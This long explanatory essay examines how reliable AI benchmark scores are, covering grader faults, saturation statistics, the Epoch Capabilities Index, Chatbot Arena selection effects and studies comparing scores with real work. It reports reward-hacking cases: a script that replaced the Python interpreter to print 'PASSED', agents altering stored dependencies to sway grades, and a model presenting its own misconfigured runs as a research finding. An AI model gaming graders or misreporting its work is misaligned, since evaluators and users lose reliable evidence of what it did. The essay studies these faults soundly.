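A model that solves 90% of the tasks would score about 69%, and one that solves 60% would score 49%, so a 30-point difference in ability shows up as 20 points. The two kinds of error cancel for a model that solves about 26%, while weaker models would score too high and stronger ones too low. These error rates are rough because they come from only 30 tasks, and real graders do not err at the same rate for every model. Still, when errors go in opposite directions, an average can look more accurate than the scores behind it.

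Something similar seems to happen on SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu gave two AI judges the description and tests of every task and asked whether any competent developer's correct fix would pass. The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks as too strict. On average, the top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Part of this gap might exist because harder tasks attract more flags, so the researchers also had a model loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Each of the top 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 tasks.

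Some of those patches may still be wrong, since looser tests pass more incorrect patches as well as more correct ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between that figure and the 61% for flagged tests is better evidence than the 61% alone that the flagged tests had been rejecting correct patches.

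Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, which studied the opposite fault by adding stricter tests to the same benchmark. These rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading entries. For an entry that solves 375 tasks, or 75%, stricter tests would remove about 75 passes and fairer ones would add 33 to 60, leaving it with 67% to 72%. The overall score would change by only a few points, although more than a hundred grades would change. The calculation is rough, because either set of new tests can be wrong and the two studies may not have used the same entries. But all 30 entries changed rank under the stricter tests alone, which matters more to someone choosing between them than the average does.

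### Graders that accept wrong or empty work

An auditor can detect a lenient grader by submitting work known to be bad. *Veritas* (2026) did this with several agent benchmarks and counted a fault only if the official grader accepted the bad work.

τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, grades partly by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the correct one. On 24 of its 146 tasks, an agent that did nothing at all passed this comparison. Part of the reason may be that some customers ask for things they aren't entitled to, so that the right response leaves the database unchanged. An agent that properly refuses then looks the same as one that never started. On another 33 tasks, the grader rejected doing nothing but accepted work that was nearly right.

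The figures were lower for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. Its graders accepted a deliberately corrupted result on 6 of 66 tasks, and those of a related science benchmark did so on 3 of 70. *Veritas* also describes a gene-analysis grader that checked the agent's list only for the genes that should have been there, so it did not penalize wrong extra genes. These counts show how many tasks had a grader that could be fooled, but they don't measure how often real models had benefited.

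SWE-Bench Pro's original software ran the tests in the same workspace the agent had just used, so changes that didn't appear in the agent's patch could affect the grade. Dan and colleagues got full credit with a script that repaired nothing and replaced the Python interpreter with a program that printed "PASSED". Some real agents, unable to download a fix, had also affected their grades by altering the stored copies of the project's dependencies. The new version copies the patch into a clean workspace and grades it there.

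### Cost, interests and unpublished labels

Expert review takes a lot of labour. OpenAI's 2024 screening required about 5,100 ratings, and its February 2026 audit required at least 828 reviews for 138 tasks. Scale's 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks its auditors had flagged. Reviewers also have to repeat this work as models improve, because some faults may be hard to notice until a model submits a good solution and fails. Three developers had approved each of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's later reviewers found faulty.

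AI auditors are far cheaper. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to audit 50 complex biology tasks for under $15 and found 83.3% of the issues that experts had identified. On another science benchmark, they found 12 faults that its authors confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of judges flagged 89% of the tasks that people had already found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4% of sound ones.

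Such success rates can be too high because the auditor may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study in which counting every flag on a faulty task as a success overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the auditing model not to mistake an agent's bad code for a fault in the benchmark.

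The surest remedy is to run the code. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 training tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. Two AI systems could call a test too strict only after it had rejected a concrete alternative fix. They sent 374 tasks to a debate, mostly because they disagreed or were unsure, and cleared 171 of them. Both systems still upheld the verdict for 963 tasks, or 43% of those audited. Running the code proves that the test rejects the alternative, but someone still has to judge whether the alternative is correct.

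Most of these auditors also had something to gain. The Decoder pointed out that calling a benchmark contaminated can cast doubt on rivals' scores. OpenAI had a more specific motive by July. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's with Opus 4.8. Datacurve's figures favoured its own product, and Scale was repairing its own benchmark. These motives don't make the findings wrong. OpenAI criticised a test it had helped to create and then one it had recommended. Scale had good reason to defend SWE-Bench Pro, but it changed more tasks than OpenAI had called broken.

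Outsiders could settle more of this if they had the verdict on each task. OpenAI published all its annotations in 2024, and Aggarwal and Hu used them two years later to check their judges. For the 2026 audits, OpenAI published its findings but not the labels for individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can remove the tasks it judged broken and recalculate a model's score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that these labels are missing and argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. SPEC also withheld the details of Intel's change to xalancbmk, but it marked every affected result, so buyers knew which scores to set aside.

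## Statistical studies of published scores

An audit requires access to the tasks and graders, and many hours of labour, whereas anyone can look for patterns in published scores for free, without running a model. Bunched scores at the top suggest that a test no longer separates the best models, and an unusually high score on a single test suggests that something other than general ability produced it. But researchers can seldom identify the cause from the scores alone, and they see only the results that somebody chose to publish.

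### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar and colleagues looked for saturation in 60 text-based language-model benchmarks, drawn mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They took the scores of the top five models on each, and 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, size, language, answer format and whether the test data were public.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the statistical error in that gap:

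index = exp[−(gap ÷ standard error)²]

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which requires a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

They calculate the standard error as if a test of n items had only √n items, because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of items and would otherwise seem to have almost no error. This choice matters a lot. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%.

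| Items in the test | Index, counting √n items | Index, counting all n items |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | below 0.01 |

The 500-item test is very highly saturated by the first method but has low saturation by the second, although a two-point gap on 500 items could still easily be luck. Akhtar and colleagues tested both methods on their 60 benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same band on a five-band scale from very low to very high.

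With the √n version, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9. "Nearly half" is therefore a reasonable summary of this index, but another defensible formula would give a different share. The index also uses the highest score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark would count as saturated if five leading models all scored around 30%, even though they failed most of the tasks. The result shows how often the leading models are hard to tell apart rather than how many benchmarks they have mastered.

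The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% of those released in the past two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, a trend that was not statistically significant on its own. The real effect of age may be larger, because benchmarks that developers had stopped reporting years ago were less likely to enter the sample. In a regression on all the properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Part of the size effect comes from the index's formula, which gives the longer test in the example above a lower index even though the models' scores are the same on both tests.

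Hiding the test data made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large benefit. A private test can also saturate because models get better at the task. Its owner may have kept the answers secret mainly to stop models memorising them, and the index cannot show whether that worked.

The evidence that expert-written tests last longer is a little better. They were less saturated than crowdsourced tests of similar age, and some, including the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after long use. But the two groups differed in age overall, and experts may have written harder questions. Multilingual tests also looked more durable until Akhtar and colleagues accounted for those tests being 16 months younger on average.

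### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Scores on a saturated benchmark are not directly comparable with scores on its replacement. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places old and new tests on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which resembles the item response theory that educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams.

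Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))]

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

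The table below shows the effect of the slope by comparing two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems for models to solve. The first two rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the others follow from the formula with its rounded slopes.

| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
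| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |
| 169 | 87% | 99% |
| 174 | 91% | over 99% |

An increase from 150 to 155 on the index corresponds to a gain of about 16 points on ARC-AGI, but an increase from 169 to 174 corresponds to a gain of less than one. Progress on ARC-AGI would therefore appear to stop while the index, which also draws on harder tests, kept rising. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, scores near the top also measure capability less precisely than a score of 50%, by a factor of about 2.3 at 95% and about five at 99%.

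Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. These scores can change after publication. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Epoch AI warns that new results can change a model's score even if the data for that model stay the same, because it estimates everything jointly. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point revision equals about eleven weeks of progress at that rate. The uncertainty in a single estimate is about as large. In the same data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 was well inside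 that interval.

### What a common factor can show

Benchmarks mostly agree about which models are better, so a single number per model can be useful. Epoch AI compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Some of this agreement only reflects the passage of time. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks whose results span a long period correlate more strongly. Two tests in the theory section's model also agreed much less about similar top systems than about a wide range of systems. A median of 0.73 is good evidence that a 2026 model is better overall than a 2023 one, but much weaker evidence about two models released in the same month.

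Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains after the common factor. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive and fairly even weights on the benchmarks that dominated it. The second, which was only borderline significant, combined good scores on operating software with poor scores on vision and advanced maths. The five models highest on it were all versions of Claude. The analysis filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may make the data look somewhat more orderly than they are.

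The large first component could reflect one underlying ability that improves a model's work on every task, or separate abilities that developers all improve because customers want them. Either would make scores rise together. The second component slightly favours separate abilities, since Anthropic's emphasis on coding did not make its models exceptional at maths, but according to the analysis, this evidence is weak. The difference matters for anyone with a new kind of task. A high ECI predicts good performance on work that no benchmark covers if there is one underlying ability, but it predicts much less if developers improved each ability separately.

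A single score can also misrank models for a particular buyer. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering they scored 164 and 167. A software company that relied on the general index would have chosen the weaker model for its purpose. Epoch AI rescales the domain scores to match the general index, so a model with a maths score of 170 performs as well on maths as a typical model with a general score of 170. Epoch AI warns in *Domain-specific ECI* against using these scores to track long-term progress in a field.

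The distances on the scale are also questionable. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions set the intervals, as they do for IQ. This seems right, because another curve could fit the same scores while stretching one part of the scale. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than a claim that progress has doubled in speed. The index also does not establish that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

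### Finding a score that does not fit

A common scale makes it possible to spot odd results. Epoch AI publishes a chart for one of its benchmarks that plots each model's score beside the score its ECI predicts. Suppose a model with a capability of 150 scores 80% on WeirdML, where the formula predicts 59%. A typical model would need a capability of about 163 to score 80%. If scores on this benchmark have a standard deviation of 7 points around the prediction, the result is three standard deviations too high. The developer may have tuned the model to the test, the model may have seen the answers, or it may really be good at machine learning, but an auditor would know which test to examine first.

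This method misses some kinds of inflation. The estimate of a model's capability includes the suspect score, so inflating that score also raises the estimate it is compared against. With four equally informative benchmarks, inflating one by the equivalent of 12 capability points raises the estimate by 3 and leaves a visible excess of only 9. Leaving the suspect benchmark out of the estimate would fix this. No statistical correction helps near a benchmark's maximum score, where a model expected to score 99% can exceed the prediction by at most one percentage point. If a developer tunes a model to every benchmark equally, the ECI rises and no score stands out. Epoch AI acknowledges that tuning can inflate its estimates, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more of it.

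SPEC's program-by-program results allow the same analysis for processors. The IBM workstation and the Pentium Pro from the earlier sections both ran the 1992 integer suite, so the ratio of their scores on each program shows where the newer machine gained most.

| Program | IBM workstation | Pentium Pro | Pentium Pro ÷ IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| li | 15.6 | 322 | 20.6 |
| eqntott | 28.9 | 733 | 25.4 |
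| gcc | 13.2 | 207 | 15.7 |
| Whole suite | 17.24 | 327 | 19.0 |

The Pentium Pro's ratio on eqntott looked very suspicious at 2.2 times its overall score, but the IBM machine also did well on that program. After allowing for that, the Pentium Pro's eqntott result was only 34% above expectation and its gcc result was 17% below, so differences of this size may be ordinary variation between chips. Yet Intel's compiler bug alone had inflated the eqntott result by a factor of nearly 1.8. Without the bug, the result would have been about 18% below expectation. Most of the error didn't show up in the comparison, either because the chip was otherwise relatively weak on eqntott or because IBM's compiler had already sped up the program on the IBM machine.

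IBM's result on matrix300 was a much clearer signal because only the compiler had changed, so nobody needed a statistical model to find the outlier. The ratios for 462.libquantum were just as easy to spot.

Redundant tests cause a different problem. Both matrix300 and nasa7 responded to cache blocking, so SPEC's overall score counted one improvement twice. AI indices face this risk too. FrontierMath, an advanced maths benchmark, appears four times in Epoch AI's list, as old and new versions of two problem sets. An AI model that improves at this kind of maths may gain on all four. After allowing for capability and difficulty, the statistical model treats the four scores as independent evidence, which probably makes its intervals a little too narrow.

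### Private tests behind a public ranking

None of these methods can use unpublished scores. On Chatbot Arena, enough scores went unpublished to affect the ranking. Users of this website enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which adjusts for the strength of each model's opponents. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of the votes between them, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%.

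In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model under private names, then publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in that period.

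Picking the highest of many noisy ratings raises the expected result even if all the versions are identical. For normally distributed ratings, the best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87. Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and reported about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. These figures conflict, because more versions cannot bring a smaller gain if everything else is equal, so neither is a firm estimate.

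The researchers also submitted models to the real site. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be chance. If those margins are 95% intervals, choosing the best of 20 identical copies would gain roughly 20 points by luck. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them.

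Only the part of such a gain that is due to chance is false. If Arena users really do prefer one version, its developer has a good reason to release it, and its rating is correct for that version. The rating misleads customers if they get a different version. Singh and colleagues note that the Arena did not guarantee that the model on its leaderboard matched the one offered to the public.

Private testing also gives companies data, because those that ran their own models on the Arena saw every question users sent to them. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment with a fixed amount of training, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited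 benefits on other tasks. The model seems to have adapted to the test's format more than it improved in general, though the gain would still help a company whose customers ask similar questions.

The ratings can also become less reliable when models are removed, and extra votes do not fix this. The Bradley–Terry model uses shared opponents to compare models that were never paired directly, and removing models can break those links. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired.

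Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than bigger rivals' models. The Arena's operators disputed the findings and said any company could submit more models. More submissions from other companies would make access fairer, but they would not remove the selection effect, which grows with the number of versions a company submits. The simplest check would be to rate each released model only on votes cast after its release, so that luck in the private tests could not affect its rating.

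Epoch AI has a related problem, because developers may report only their better results. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results for others from independent leaderboards, whose operators publish scores regardless of how well a model does. This helps with selective reporting by developers, unless the leaderboard lets them choose which scores to publish.

### Critics of benchmarks and the case for rankings

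The most sweeping criticism came from Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), who argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that tests such as ImageNet could not support claims about "visual understanding" in general, because any benchmark is a finite collection that somebody chose for a particular setting. They compared general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's story that claims to contain everything in the world. They did not deny that such tests are useful.

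Epoch AI's correlations are a partial answer. If a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on quite different ones, a narrow test carries some general information. But the correlations are only between benchmarks, most of which require answers that are easy to grade, so they cannot show whether the common factor extends to work that nobody has turned into a test.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and recommend that developers define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, and choose tasks that represent it. They also recommend preparing for contamination, acknowledging the limits of reused data, comparing models with proper statistics, analysing errors, and arguing explicitly for the validity of the result. A table of scores may show that two models are too close to separate, but analysing the scores alone cannot establish that a test of word problems measures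 reasoning.

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the experiments on training for the test task, thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Yet he argues that a ranking can remain informative even when the scores behind it do not. The standard example is the remake of ImageNet, which lowered models' scores but hardly changed their order.

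If every manufacturer's compiler had made the Matrix300 program nine times as fast, every SPEC89 score would have risen by about 25%. The order of the machines would have stayed the same, so buyers could still have used the scores to compare them. But if only one manufacturer had had the new compiler, its machines would have moved up the ranking without running most other programs any faster.

The main condition is therefore that all the systems have had similar preparation, and language models often don't meet it. Hardt proposes routinely giving every model the same training before each test, as in those earlier experiments. In a trial with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, rankings agreed poorly across benchmarks before this training and much better after it. A single number per model then accounted for nearly all the differences in score. This supports the view that uneven preparation had caused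 much of the disagreement. But the new ranking describes what models can do after further training, so it may be wrong for a customer who will use them as sold. Outsiders can also seldom train commercial models this way, because the developers keep the parameters private.

A ranking is also reliable only when the gaps between scores are larger than the errors in them. The models in the ImageNet study spanned years of progress and varied widely in accuracy. The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified were much closer together, and stricter tests changed their order. A buyer can trust a ranking to separate this year's best models from those of two years ago, but the order of the top five is weak evidence of which is better.

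Even a perfectly reliable ranking is enough for only some decisions. A company can use it to choose which of two models to try first. But to decide whether to let a model repair its software without supervision, the company needs to know how often the repairs will be wrong, because even the top-ranked model may fail too often.

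## Comparisons of scores with real work

Re-tests, audits and statistics can show that something is wrong with a score, but not how much the problem matters to someone using the system for work. The most direct evidence comes from giving the system real work and judging the result as an employer or client would, because that is the outcome the score was meant to predict. A reviewer can test a processor this way in minutes by timing a video encoder. Testing an AI model takes real projects, skilled people to judge them and often months, during which developers release new models, so these studies usually describe models that many of their readers have already replaced. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a trial of early-2025 coding tools in July 2025 and its results on late-2025 tools in February 2026.

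### Developers with and without AI

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. Each chose tasks from their own to-do list, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, METR then chose at random whether the developer could use AI tools such as the code editor Cursor Pro. Without random assignment, developers might have used AI mainly on the tasks that suited it, which would have made the tools look better than they were.

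The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 40%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

By the time of the trial, the best models could solve more than half of SWE-bench Verified. The trial didn't prove those scores wrong, because the benchmark measures whether a model working alone can fix a bug, while the trial measured how fast people worked on code they already knew very well. Someone who knows the code that well may spend longer explaining a task to a model and checking its answer than doing the task, while a newcomer to the same project might save hours. The trial did refute the common inference from the scores that a model able to fix most bugs must save an expert time.

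In its follow-up, METR (2026) found signs that AI's effect on developers' speed had changed. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The change among the original developers, from 19% more time to 18% less, is a little over twice its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it is probably more than luck. But only some of the original developers came back, and they may differ from the others.

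METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the trial lost the developers and tasks for which AI helped most. Developers who rely on AI have good reason to refuse to join a study that randomly forbids it, or to withhold certain tasks from the study. Suppose AI saves a developer 40% of the time on a third of their equally long tasks and 5% on the rest. The true average saving is about 17%, but if the developer withholds the first group, the trial measures 5%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis, starts from an overall speedup of 6% and reaches about 20% after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. It uses values chosen to favour a large gain, so the 20% figure shows how much selection could plausibly hide and is not a best estimate.

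Surveys avoid the selection problem but rely on people's estimates of their own gains, which the first trial found to be unreliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI made respondents three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. For March 2025, respondents estimated 1.3 times the value, although the trial had found developers working more slowly with AI at about that time. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind.

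### Patches that pass the tests

Maintainers of real software projects consider more than test results when deciding whether to accept a repair. METR (2026) asked maintainers to make this decision about AI-written repairs to projects in SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 repairs. The agents that wrote the repairs dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025.

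Maintainers are inconsistent too, and may reject a patch that their own project once accepted. METR therefore divided their acceptance rate for AI patches that had passed the tests by their acceptance rate for human-written patches. If they accepted 40% of the AI patches and 80% of the human ones, for example, the adjusted rate would be 50%. The actual adjusted rate was about half. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the maintainers' acceptance rate differed from the automated score by an average of 24 percentage points.

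Maintainers refused some patches because they were badly written, some because they broke other code, and some because they failed at their main task. Better tests would catch the patches that didn't work or broke other code, but probably not most of the badly written ones. The stricter tests described in the section on audits rejected about a fifth of the patches that the original tests had accepted. If they rejected the same share here, they would catch about two fifths of the patches the maintainers refused. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies looked at different agents.

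METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted its work once, whereas a human developer would get comments and try again, so the acceptance rate describes first drafts. A team with time to review drafts and return them for revision could use many more of them, but it would have to count the reviewer's hours as part of the total effort.

### Freelance projects and office work

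The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete paid freelance projects. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with the version a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

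*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in October 2025. The latest record dates from July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and The Decoder lists the scores by model.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
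| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be luck. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the index's makers also gave the newer models stronger scaffolding (the software around a model), so better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5%.

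The rate changes slowly at first because a project counts only if it reaches the professional's standard. An agent whose animations improve from terrible to mediocre doesn't raise its rate. Suppose the quality of an agent's work is normally distributed across projects. At a rate of 2.5%, its average work is about two standard deviations below the professional's level, and at 16.1% it is about one below. Another improvement of the same size would take the rate to about 50%. Real projects may not follow this distribution, but the example shows why a low automation rate is weak evidence that the next few years will look like the last one.

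Models did much better on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. It has 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public, from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and judge which is better. In December 2025, GPT-5.2's work matched or beat the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). A later update put the best model at about 74%.

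GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare models with professionals and count equal work as a success, so the difference between 71% on GDPval and the low single figures on the Remote Labor Index that same winter must come largely from the tasks. GDPval tasks involve things like reports and spreadsheets, and the model is given the material it needs. The Remote Labor Index includes long projects in 3D design and video. Even a high score on either would leave out a good deal of most jobs, including deciding what needs doing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

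The latest GDPval results come from an adaptation by Artificial Analysis, which gives models Elo ratings, a scale first used in chess. The ratings compare models with each other but don't measure how often a model matches a professional. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index but is sixth here with 1,830, much as chips with faster clocks once lost to slower-clocked ones on real applications. However, each rating has a margin of about 25 points, and Opus 5.5's 36-point lead over Fable 5.2 means it would win only about 55% of comparisons between them.

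A lower rating can also reflect less effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, although it did better on several other tests. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. It may have been able to do better work but stopped too early. A customer who didn't know to ask for more would still receive the weaker report.

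The choice of jobs also affects the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

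### Epoch AI's own jobs

Epoch AI, which runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, also tested models on the work of its own staff. In an early attempt by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, AI failed every task. In October 2026 the organisation tried again with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

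In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff graded the models' work against the same rubric they would use for a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had handed it in. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its test runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A beginner might also set the limit too low, but presenting the failures as a finding would mislead anyone who trusted the report.

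In the November round, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tied on the organisation's own index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. By contrast, OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2 Astra's work under the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

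OpenAI's newer model thus did no better on average than its predecessor had in October, though it scored higher on the index. The trials are too small for this to be strong evidence against the index. With 11 tasks, if the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points is then probably real, but its true size could be from a few points to about 30.

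No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI had removed one task that AI could already do. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failure even as the organisation gives models more of its work. The staff might also have been strict because they were judging their own possible replacements, though Epoch AI had little reason to discredit its own index.

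### Why a model can score well and work badly

When a model does worse on real work than its benchmark score suggests, the score may be inflated. If so, the models with the largest gaps should also lose the most points when retested on new questions. Studies of real work rarely include such a retest, so their results seldom show whether inflation or something else caused the gap.

A score earned without gaming the test can also leave out abilities that the work needs. In November 2026, METR added more tasks that require judgement to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than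 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models showed a similar weakness when asked to do research from start to finish. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a hard comparison, since the paper's method was good enough to publish and most human researchers probably couldn't match it on demand either.

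One plausible reason judgement lags is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, but had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to check, so their scores may rise fastest on the part of a job that developers find easiest to train models to do.

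*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between benchmark results and real work by comparing the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 41 times Google's. The task lengths that METR measures with its own tests have lately doubled about every four months. At that pace, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months, so real work would be less than two years behind the tests. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The comparison is rough, because Naam converted index scores into task lengths and the companies' own tasks differ from METR's.

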